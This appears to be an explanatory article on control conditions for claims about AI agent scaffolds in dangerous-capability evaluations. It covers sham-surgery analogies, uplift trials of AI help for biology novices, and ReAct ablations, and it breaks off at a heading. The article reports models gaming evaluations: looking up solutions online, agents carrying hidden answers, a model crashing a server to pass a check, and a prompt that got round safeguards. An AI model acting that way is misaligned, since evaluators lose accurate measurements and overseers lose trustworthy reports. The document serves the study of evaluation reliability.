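# Control conditions for claims about agent scaffolds in dangerous capability evaluations

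## What a scaffold is and what a claim about one asserts

AI developers and government institutes test language models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks. They usually test a model inside a scaffold, which consists of instructions, worked examples, software tools and a program that coordinates them with the model. A model often scores much higher in one scaffold than in another, and the builders of the better scaffold usually have a theory about which component caused the improvement. Experimenters test such theories with control conditions, in which they run the same model again without that component, or with a sham in its place, and measure how much of the gain remains.

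### A fixed model and a small loop

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns text. Its internal numbers stay fixed once training ends. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026), and it cannot open a file or run a program. It can only return text that requests such an action, and other software must read the request and carry it out.

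Take a harmless task. A file holds a year of daily rainfall figures, and the question is which month was wettest. A minimal scaffold might work like this:

1. The scaffold's code assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It contains instructions (put any Python code after the word RUN, put the final answer after the word ANSWER), one exemplar, and the question. An exemplar is a worked example for the model to follow, in this case a solved question about a file of temperatures.
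2. The model returns RUN and a few lines of Python that add up a column named "rainfall" by month. Nothing has run yet.
3. The scaffold finds the word RUN, executes the code and gets an error, because the column's real name is "rain_mm".
4. For the retry, the scaffold adds the error message to all the earlier text and sends the whole of it to the model again, since the model has kept nothing.
5. The model returns corrected code. The scaffold runs it and sends back twelve monthly totals.
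6. The model returns ANSWER and "October". The scaffold ends the loop and submits "October" to the grader, a separate program that compares it with the stored answer.

Small edits to this code would change the score without any change in the model. A scaffold that stopped at the first error would score zero here. If the exemplar used a column named "rain_mm", the error would probably never occur. A scaffold that calculated the totals itself, then asked which of twelve numbers is largest, would leave the model almost nothing to do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues go through the same pipeline in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and count every step around the model's own output as a decision by the scaffold's builder: what the model sees, how the code parses its output, when to retry, and when to stop.

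A scaffold is also commonly called a "harness." Hugging Face's glossary uses "scaffold" for the instructions and formats and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two as synonyms and adds that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and model together.

### Why evaluators build scaffolds

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, distinguishes this potential for harm from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output.

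The results matter because they are compared with capability thresholds, the levels of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or restrictions, such as tighter security or a limited release. An evaluator who gives the model a poor prompt and no tools may report that it falls below a threshold, and a more skilful user may then get it to reach that threshold.

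Elicitation is the work done after training to get the best performance from a model. Scaffolding is a large part of it. The techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include using prompts that split a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having model instances criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it reaches with better elicitation.

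Evaluators have to judge how much effort to put into elicitation. The AI Security Institute relates its experiments to the skills and computing resources of different kinds of malicious actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer half marks on this point. The developer's policy committed it to using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but did not relate that effort to what a real attacker might manage. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the aim of elicitation as whatever level suits what the evaluator set out to measure, which is not always the maximum.

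### Five inputs to a score

For a given set of tasks, a score depends on at least five things:

S(m, c, e, b, j)

Here m is the model and c is the scaffold's instructions, tools and control code. The exemplars, e, are also part of the scaffold, but they have their own letter because an experimenter can easily change them alone. The budget, b, covers attempts, time, money and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The scorer, j, marks each run as a pass or a fail. Zhang and colleagues use a shorter form, B(M, H), where H is everything around the model.

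Now suppose that a developer announces that a new scaffold adds 30 points. The claim sounds as if it were about c. Written out, it is usually this:

S(m, c₁, e₁, b₁, j₁) − S(m, c₀, e₀, b₀, j₀) = 50 − 20 = 30

Four inputs changed together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old setup scores 38 with the new one's budget, 45 when it also gets the new exemplars, and 47 when the new scorer is used as well. The new instructions and code then account for the last 3 points. The points credited to each input depend partly on the order in which the inputs are changed, because the inputs interact. Extra attempts, for instance, help less when a setup already succeeds on its first try. The scaffold's effect can also depend on the model, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a scaffold that makes the model check its own work, which should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

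Published comparisons are mostly between bundles of this kind. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Zhang and colleagues cite 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard scaffold and 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Six leading models in the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. But the move to Claude Code also changed the execution environment, the tools and the handling of context together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across coding scaffolds, while newer models ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The lowest of the newer figures is for Claude Opus 4 and the highest is for Opus 4.5, so the model, m, also varied in that comparison. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did measure a 28-point swing within a single model.

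### What else could have raised the score

The commonest rival explanation is more attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at every task has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, then:

- one attempt: 1 − 0.8 = 20%
- five attempts: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%
- ten attempts: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The model did not improve between the first line and the last. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so success rises more slowly with additional attempts. If half of the tasks are impossible and the other half succeed 40% of the time, the first attempt yields 20%, but five attempts yield only 46%. The opposite measure, which Anthropic writes pass^k, counts a task as solved only if every attempt succeeds, so a 75% success rate per attempt falls to about 42% over three attempts. That measure matters to an airline with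 a booking agent, whereas an attacker who needs only one working break-in cares about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

Budgets can also differ without anyone reporting it. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task between scaffolds whose pass rates, for the same model, were 0 to 8 points apart.

If a scaffold's exemplars closely resemble the test tasks, the model may only need to copy a pattern. In the extreme case, the exemplars are the test tasks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents, withdrew one scaffold's results after finding benchmark tasks among its exemplars. Tuning prompts on the same items that produce the final score is a milder version of this fault. The International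 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks such tuning among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Answers and hints also leak by other routes. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes one agent that carried encrypted solutions inside its program file, and another whose setup uploaded the folder of tests for each task, which its makers say was an accident. Sometimes the model finds the solution itself. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports from a search of logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the model succeeded by looking up the solution online. That is too rare to explain a 30-point gain, though the rate would depend on whether the scaffold offers internet access.

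A scaffold's code can also do part of the task itself. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine security flaws in a small program and built a pipeline around a model of 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The pipeline also contained pattern-matching rules, hand-written test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. It found all nine flaws. With the handcrafted parts switched off, the same model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line for two. The stripped version earned credit only for verified lines or crashes, so stricter scoring may explain some of the gap. It can hardly explain most of it, because the full pipeline credited the model with only one flaw, which another component had already found.

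A scaffold can also change the form of the task. On HAL's airline customer-service test, one scaffold puts the airline's policy directly into the model's instructions, while the other, a general-purpose one, leaves the policy in a file that the model has to open. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the general-purpose scaffold trailed by 13 points across nine models. Liu traced that gap to the grader, which ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way. That happened in 98% of the other scaffold's runs but only 51% of the general-purpose scaffold's, and each ungraded run counted as a failure. After Liu graded every run under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose scaffold rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but the score on tasks that require a change also rose, from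 28% to 33%. A grader can also be too lenient. In Hamin and Edelman's logs, at least 4.8% of runs on an internal hacking benchmark passed because the model crashed the target server when it was supposed to exploit a specific flaw.

The last rival explanation is chance, which is hard to rule out in small evaluations. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score by 0.267 on a retail customer-service test. GPT-4o attempted each of the 15 tasks once per scaffold, so the difference is four tasks. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 18 percentage points, and a 27-point gap would be weak evidence of a scaffold effect. However, the same scaffold scored lowest with all three models tested, which is some evidence against chance.

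### Two questions about the same number

Whether all this discredits a high score depends on which of two questions the evaluator wanted to answer. The upper-bound question is whether any realistic actor could get the model to a given level by any means. The attribution question is which ingredient produced the gain and whether the gain carries over to other tasks and models.

Suppose that a control run shows a scaffold's reasoning procedure to be idle, and that one superbly chosen exemplar did all the work. For attribution the original claim is wrong, and a critic would fairly call the gain an artifact. But an attacker can write a superb exemplar too. For the upper-bound question the model did reach that level, and the finding stands. The rival explanations differ a good deal in this respect:

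| What raised the score | Input | Does it count towards the upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | b | Yes, if the attacker can afford them and can recognise a success |
| Exemplars close to the task | e | Yes, if someone could write them without already having the answer |
| Leaked answers or hints | c or e | Only if the attacker would have the same information |
| Work done by code | c | Yes, as a capability of the whole system, if the attacker can build or obtain the code |
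| Easier task format | c | Only if the attacker can put the real task in that form |
| Lenient scoring | j | No |
| Chance | none | No |

In the planted-flaw experiment, the code accounts for nearly all of the result. The answer to the upper-bound question depends on the attacker, because although the pipeline runs on a consumer laptop, building it took months of design work and specialist knowledge of software flaws. Riegler and colleagues accept that this is a real barrier for the median attacker but hardly one for state-aligned groups or organised criminals, and they expect it to fall once someone publishes a scaffold. It is less clear how far the pipeline's abilities extend, because the team refined it over five versions against those same nine flaws, and they make no claim about software in general.

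Attribution still matters to people who worry mainly about the worst case, because restrictions usually fall on models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Riegler and colleagues report that, as Anthropic understood it, the trigger was a prompt that got round the safeguards, in essence by asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The dispute was over how much the prompt and the model had added to what anyone could already do, not whether the model had found the flaws. The government lifted the directive on 30 June. Withholding one model achieves little if a scaffold's results come mostly from its code, but if they come mostly from the model, the next model may do more inside the same scaffold.

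Whether a gain carries over seems to depend on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 (uncertainty range near zero to 0.58) for a set of web-browsing tasks. The paper advises that evaluators interested in the model should test it in several scaffolds, while those interested in a particular deployed system can treat the scaffold as part of what the test measures.

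## Control groups in trials with people: sham surgery and AI assistance in biology

Surgeons faced the attribution question long before AI evaluators did. Along with the step meant to treat the condition, such as tying off an artery, an operation involves rest, painkillers, a night in hospital, an exercise programme and a confident specialist who expects the patient to improve. Any of these could contribute to the improvement. Patients also tend to seek surgery when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would feel better a few months later without any treatment.

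Suppose, for simplicity, that these influences add up. The average improvement in three groups of patients would then be:

- untreated patients: natural course
- patients with a sham operation: natural course + everything around the step
- patients with the real operation: natural course + everything around the step + the step itself

If researchers compare a real operation with no treatment, they cannot separate the effect of the surgical step being tested from the effects of everything around it. A sham operation keeps the incision, the drugs, the operating theatre and the aftercare, and omits only that step. Researchers can then attribute any difference in outcomes between the real and sham groups to the step.

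### Two operations that failed against a sham

In the 1950s, surgeons treated angina, the chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart muscle, by tying off the two internal mammary arteries in the chest, which they hoped would send more blood to the heart. *An Evaluation of Internal-Mammary-Artery Ligation by a Double-Blind Technic* (Cobb, Thomas and colleagues, 1959) describes a test of the operation in which neither patients nor assessors knew who had received it. *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris* (Dimond, Kittle and Crockett), published the following April, describes a similar test on 18 patients. The surgeon tied off the arteries of 13 patients, chosen at random. The other five had the same incision under the same local anaesthetic, and the surgeon exposed their arteries but did not tie them off.

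All 18 patients reported less angina straight after the operation. The improvement lasted in ten of the 13 patients who had the real operation and all five who had the sham. One sham patient said he had felt the difference the moment the arteries were tied off. Another told his doctor six weeks after the operation that he felt much better, and died the next day. The cardiologists also recorded heart signals during exercise. In 13 of the 15 patients with lasting relief, about the same effort as before still produced an abnormal trace. Both procedures would therefore count as successes by the patients' accounts but not by the traces. Five sham patients are too few to exclude a modest advantage for the real operation, but the results show no sign of one.

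*A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002) was ten times larger. American surgeons were then performing more than 650,000 of these operations a year, at roughly $5,000 each, and about half of the patients in studies without a control group reported relief. The trial randomised 180 patients to three groups: 61 had the joint flushed out, 59 had it flushed out and damaged tissue shaved and trimmed, and 60 had sham surgery.

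For the sham, the surgeon made three small cuts, asked for the usual instruments, moved the knee about and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of flushing the joint. No instrument entered the joint. The patient stayed in theatre for as long as a real operation would have taken, and spent the night on a ward where the nurses did not know which procedure each patient had had. The match was imperfect, since the sham patients received a tranquilliser and an opioid while the others had a general anaesthetic. To check whether the deception had worked, the researchers asked patients to guess their group. After two weeks, 13.8% of the sham patients and 13.2% of the others guessed that they had received the sham.

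After two years, average pain on a 100-point scale was 51.6 in the sham group, 53.7 after flushing and 51.4 after flushing and trimming. Moseley and colleagues made 84 comparisons across all the measures and follow-up dates, and in 72 of them the 95% confidence interval excluded a benefit large enough for patients to notice. This makes the result much stronger than if they had only failed to find a difference. How far it applies to other patients is less certain, because 44% of those eligible declined to take part and nearly all participants were men at a single veterans' hospital.

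### Stents, where the answer depended on the drugs

Real treatments can also beat a sham. Cardiologists treat angina by opening a narrowed artery and holding it open with a small tube called a stent. In the ORBITA trial (Al-Lamee et al., 2018), doctors put patients on thorough drug treatment and then randomised 200 of them to a stent or a sham procedure. After six weeks, exercise time had improved by 16.6 seconds more in the stent group than in the sham group (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0 seconds). In ORBITA-2 (Rajkumar et al., 2023), the same research group took patients off their angina drugs beforehand. Among 301 patients, the average angina score after 12 weeks was 2.9 with a stent and 5.6 with the sham, where lower is better.

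The two trials also differed in size and in their main outcome, so the drugs may not explain all of the difference in results. But a stent plausibly adds less when drugs already control the symptoms. Likewise, a control run on a scaffold measures what an ingredient adds to one particular setup.

Wartolowska and colleagues' 2014 review of 53 placebo-controlled surgical trials found that patients given sham surgery improved in 39 of them, and that in 27 the real operation did no better than the sham. Researchers tend to run such trials on operations that somebody already doubts, so 27 out of 53 is not a failure rate for surgery in general.

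### What a sham scaffold keeps

A sham scaffold keeps the length, model calls, tools and format of a real scaffold but removes the ingredient that is supposed to do the work. Its parts correspond fairly closely to those of the sham knee operation:

| Sham knee operation | Sham scaffold |
|---|---|
| The same cuts, instruments and sounds | A prompt of the same length and format |
| The same time in theatre | The same number of calls, tokens and attempts |
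| The same exercises, walking aids and painkillers | The same tools, error messages and retry rules |
| Assessors who do not know the patient's group | The same scorer, with no information about the condition |
| No flushing or trimming | No trace of the ingredient under test |

In the notation S(m, c, e, b, j), the real and sham runs use the same model m, budget b and scorer j, and differ in only one part of c or e.

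Suppose a builder working on the rainfall task credits a gain to a new instruction that tells the model to write a plan before any code. Deleting the instruction would be the equivalent of a no-treatment group, but it would remove an extra call to the model and several hundred tokens of text along with the plan. A sham instruction would tell the model to write the same amount about the scenery around the weather station. If the score falls back to its old level, the content of the plan mattered, and if it stays up, the extra call or text was enough. Researchers have already tried placebo thoughts of roughly this kind in prompts.

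### Where the medical analogy breaks

Although a model has no expectation of recovery and no illness that can improve by itself, its results can still improve by chance. An evaluator who tries a new scaffold only on tasks the model has failed will see some successes even if the scaffold doesn't help, just as a surgeon who operates on people at their worst will see some of them improve anyway. If the model succeeds on a fifth of its attempts at such tasks, rerunning the old scaffold would also "fix" about a fifth of them. That rerun is the equivalent of a no-treatment control, which is the right control here and takes little extra work.

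The larger difference from sham surgery is that a model reads the sham, so the sham itself can change the score. Splashing water beside a knee does nothing to the joint, but several hundred irrelevant words in a prompt may distract a model and lower its score. The real scaffold would then beat the sham even if the ingredient being tested were useless. The filler might also contain an accidental hint, which would hide a real effect, or be odd enough that the model suspects it is being tested. Evaluators can guard against these problems by writing several different shams and adding a third condition with neither the ingredient nor the filler. If the sham scores lower than this third condition, the filler has hurt the model's performance.

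The evaluator's expectations can still bias the comparison. Someone who believes in a new scaffold may spend three weeks refining its prompts and an afternoon on the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments in which people work with or without AI, describes the same problem in a researcher who is enthusiastic about AI and gives the AI group a fuller introduction. The knee surgeon had to know which operation to perform. To limit the effect of that knowledge, the surgeon opened the envelope only once the patient was in the operating suite and took no part in assessing the results. An evaluator could take similar precautions by giving both scaffolds the same tuning time on practice tasks separate from the test, freezing them before the test, and not telling human graders which scaffold produced each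 result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state whether human graders worked blind, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether both scaffolds received equal tuning effort.

In other ways a sham is much easier to run on a model than on a person. An evaluator can put the same fixed model through both conditions hundreds of times with no memory carried over, whereas a surgeon cannot compare two operations on the same knee. Nobody has to undergo an incision for the experiment either, and in the knee trial two patients had minor complications after their procedures.

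### Trials of AI help for novices

AI safety researchers have adopted the randomised trial from medicine, but mostly without sham controls. In a human uplift trial, researchers give some participants access to AI, withhold it from the others, and measure the uplift as the difference in how well the two groups perform a task. Participants with AI access do much of what a scaffold's code does in other evaluations, deciding what to ask, when to try again and which answer to trust.

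*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, run by the research nonprofit Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together the tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before randomisation. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

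The preregistered main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%; P = 0.759). So few people succeeded that the comparison is very imprecise, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

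In the secondary results, the AI group had higher completion rates on four of the five tasks. The widest gap was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3% (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, it was 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). Neither result is firm, because *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of P < 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, and a gap could have appeared by chance on any of several tasks.

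Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. When they split the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22. Large effects therefore look unlikely, and a modest one looks more likely than not. The trial was unlikely to settle the question because it was planned around expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates that occurred, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

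*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with results more favourable to AI. Ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory attempted a three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without finished. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished, and laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time.

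The team was more interested in how people used the model than in the totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, though some volunteers found that its long answers slowed them down.

The largest gains come from a computer-based study led by the company Scale AI, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-seven novices worked on questions and design problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it, and the other 47 stayed in one condition. People with AI scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the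 average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without.

AI raised novices' accuracy in the study from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. The study's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is actually an odds ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) repeats the headline claim in a table of uplift trials. The effect is still large, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

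### Why the computer study found so much more

Differences between the models do not explain the gap, since participants in the Scale AI and Active Site studies used many of the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Chance is also an unconvincing explanation, because the two studies' intervals barely overlap. At a starting accuracy of 5%, the Scale AI interval corresponds to multiplying accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3, while Active Site's interval for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62.

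The most likely reason is that the two studies measured success differently. In the computer study, participants had to give an answer, often by choosing from a list, and a model can do that alone. Models working alone often beat the people using them. On a molecular biology test, they scored 0.492, against 0.253 for novices with AI. In the AI group, 80.5% reported getting direct answers to key questions, so a novice could gain a good deal by copying the model's answers. In the laboratory study, participants still had to do the work by hand, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

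Results from one benchmark in the Scale AI study may indicate where AI helped participants. On a long virology design problem, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582. The researchers gave every participant the scientific paper the problem is based on, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for the right literature, where AI would have helped most. They may be right, but the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. A follow-up could test the explanation by giving the paper to only half of the participants in each group.

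The novices' skill with the models probably mattered too. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have raised the results much. One of the trial's co-authors argues in a post for the evaluation group METR that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because participants are slow to learn how to use the models and outside developers need months to build good tools on top of them. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against reading their result as a worst case or as an estimate of what AI would add with better scaffolding. The average result for untrained novices using mid-2025 models therefore gives little reassurance about the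 upper bound, because a determined attacker may be more skilled than the average participant and will have newer models.

### Why the control was internet access

Both of the larger studies compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone, as did earlier studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 red-team exercise with 15 teams and an OpenAI trial with 100 experts and students, neither of which found a statistically significant gain. This comparison suits the policy question, because a government considering restrictions on a model wants to know what the model adds to the resources a malicious novice already has, such as search engines, textbooks and videos.

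The trial leaves the attribution question mostly open. People in the AI group also have a chat window, patient replies and a reason to feel optimistic, and any effect of these is counted as an effect of AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues acknowledge that expectations could have biased their results, and explain that they did not blind participants because no placebo for a language model exists. Such a placebo would be hard to make, because participants would soon notice useless answers, and a chatbot good enough to fool them for eight weeks would be giving them real help.

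*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a partial remedy, a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. This removes differences in screen design but not differences in what participants expect, because they can see that the AI is missing. The control group could instead use an older, weaker model in the same chat window. Participants might then not know which version they had, and the trial would measure what the newer model adds over the older one. Regulators sometimes need that figure, but it cannot replace a comparison with no AI.

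Expectation probably does not account for the main findings, though how much it matters is uncertain. Hope may raise effort, but effort alone seems unlikely to take novices from 5% to 17% on questions that the models can often answer unaided. In the Active Site trial, optimism should have favoured the AI group, but that group did no better on the main outcome. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with it became less convinced that it had.

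### When the control group gets AI anyway

A control group with internet access works only if its members get no help from AI. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so a participant who searches Google may receive a language model's answer without asking for one. Participants can also open a chatbot at home. Either way, some of the control group receives the treatment, which researchers call contamination, and the measured uplift shrinks.

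Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it. If a quarter of the control group uses AI and gets the full benefit, that group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15. This error is a concern for safety evaluators because it makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

Active Site took the stronger precautions. It blocked known AI tools, including the summaries in search engines, on the participants' devices and on the network. It shut off email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post. In the exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Even if those four had received AI's full benefit, the measured effect would have been only about a twentieth smaller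 than the true one. The survey depends on honest answers, but contamination would have had to be many times greater to hide a large uplift.

The Scale AI team relied more on participants' cooperation. It told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries, and it logged every model call on its own platform. The team could not rule out that control participants used models elsewhere, but it notes that most participants in the written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for a good score. Any such cheating would have made the large gain look smaller, so it cannot explain the gain.

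In the Los Alamos trial, an expert offered help whenever a volunteer in either group was stuck. This contaminated the control group, because it gave them much of the help the model was meant to provide. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the success rates are therefore not a reliable guide to what novices can do alone.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring both groups with activity logs or screen recordings. It also advises researchers to base the main analysis on the groups as randomised, regardless of what people used, because excluding participants who broke the rules can leave groups that are no longer alike.

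Blocking all AI makes a control group less realistic, because fewer and fewer people use the internet without search summaries or free chatbots. It also means the trial measures the contribution of AI as a whole. A developer deciding whether to release another model needs to know what that model adds to the AI that is already public, so its control group should also have access to the public models.

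## ReAct prompting: placebo thoughts and swapped examples

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, prompts a model to write short notes to itself between actions. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) credited large gains to these notes, and developers widely adopted the method. Two years later, another team replaced the notes with a stock phrase, and some models did about as well as before. The experiment resembles a sham-surgery control, although the stock phrase may have had effects of its own.

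### The original comparison

A simple scaffold lets a model return actions. ReAct also lets it return a "thought", a line of free text that has no effect outside the prompt. The scaffold replies "OK" and keeps the thought in the prompt, where the model can read it at every later step. The model might use a thought to split a goal into parts, record that one part is finished, or guess where to look next. It learns to write thoughts from examples in the prompt, in which a person solved similar tasks and wrote thoughts along the way.

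Yao and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly on AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. A household can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. The player types commands in a fixed form, such as "take apple 3 from garbagecan 1", and an invalid command gets the reply "Nothing happens."

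For each task type, the team wrote out three solved games and combined them into six prompts of two games each, so the examples always matched the type of task being tested. The control condition, called Act, used the same solved games with the thoughts deleted. Google's PaLM-540B played 134 games with each prompt. It solved 45% of them with the best Act prompt. With the six ReAct prompts, it solved 57% on average, ranging from 48% with the worst to 71% with the best.

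The headline scores, 71% for ReAct and 45% for Act, are each the best of six prompts, so this selection does not obviously favour ReAct. But 71% overstates what a user should expect from a prompt chosen in advance. The 26-point gap over 134 games is much too large to be due to chance. ReAct also beat Act by 40.0% to 30.1% on an online shopping test, but by only about two points on each of two tests that involve looking things up in Wikipedia.

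Act is a no-treatment control. In another condition, closer to a sham, the team rewrote the thoughts to restate only the goal and the current step, leaving out any judgement about whether a step was complete or where an object was likely to be. The best prompt of this kind solved 53% of tasks, which suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered for PaLM.

### Thoughts moved, reversed and replaced

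Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, repeated the AlfWorld test with four newer models. They used the prompts and game code that Yao and colleagues had released, editing the exemplars one feature at a time. They also gave Claude models an extra instruction, because those models scored zero without it.

In the ordinary version of one exemplar, the player has to find an apple and put it on a side table. The first thought lists the places where an apple is likely to be, and later thoughts announce that the player has found the apple and should pick it up, then put it down. The main edits were:

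- **Thoughts at the front.** The exemplar gives all the reasoning in one block before the first action.
- **Reversed.** The reasoning is the same but its steps come in the opposite order, so that "next, I need to take the apple" precedes the news that the player has found one.
- **Placebo.** Every thought becomes "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."
- **No thoughts.** The exemplar contains only actions, including two invalid ones that get the reply "Nothing happens."
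- **Renamed.** Synonyms replace the names of objects and places, so that a fridge becomes a refrigerator. The test game keeps the old names.
- **Swapped.** One or both exemplars come from a different type of task.

The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReAct (base) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
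| Thoughts at the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| No thoughts | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Renamed | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One exemplar swapped | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both exemplars swapped | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success depends little on placing thoughts between actions or on the content of those thoughts. They attribute that success to the similarity between the exemplars and the test task, which lets the model imitate a solution without reasoning its way to one.

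There is good evidence that the models did not need to see reasoning and action alternate. Moving the thoughts to the front raised the scores of all three GPT models by 17 to 20 points, while Claude 3 Opus lost less than 7 points, which is within the range of chance. The results with reversed exemplars are less informative, because a model that used the thoughts could still find the same information in those exemplars.

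### Was the placebo as good as the real thing?

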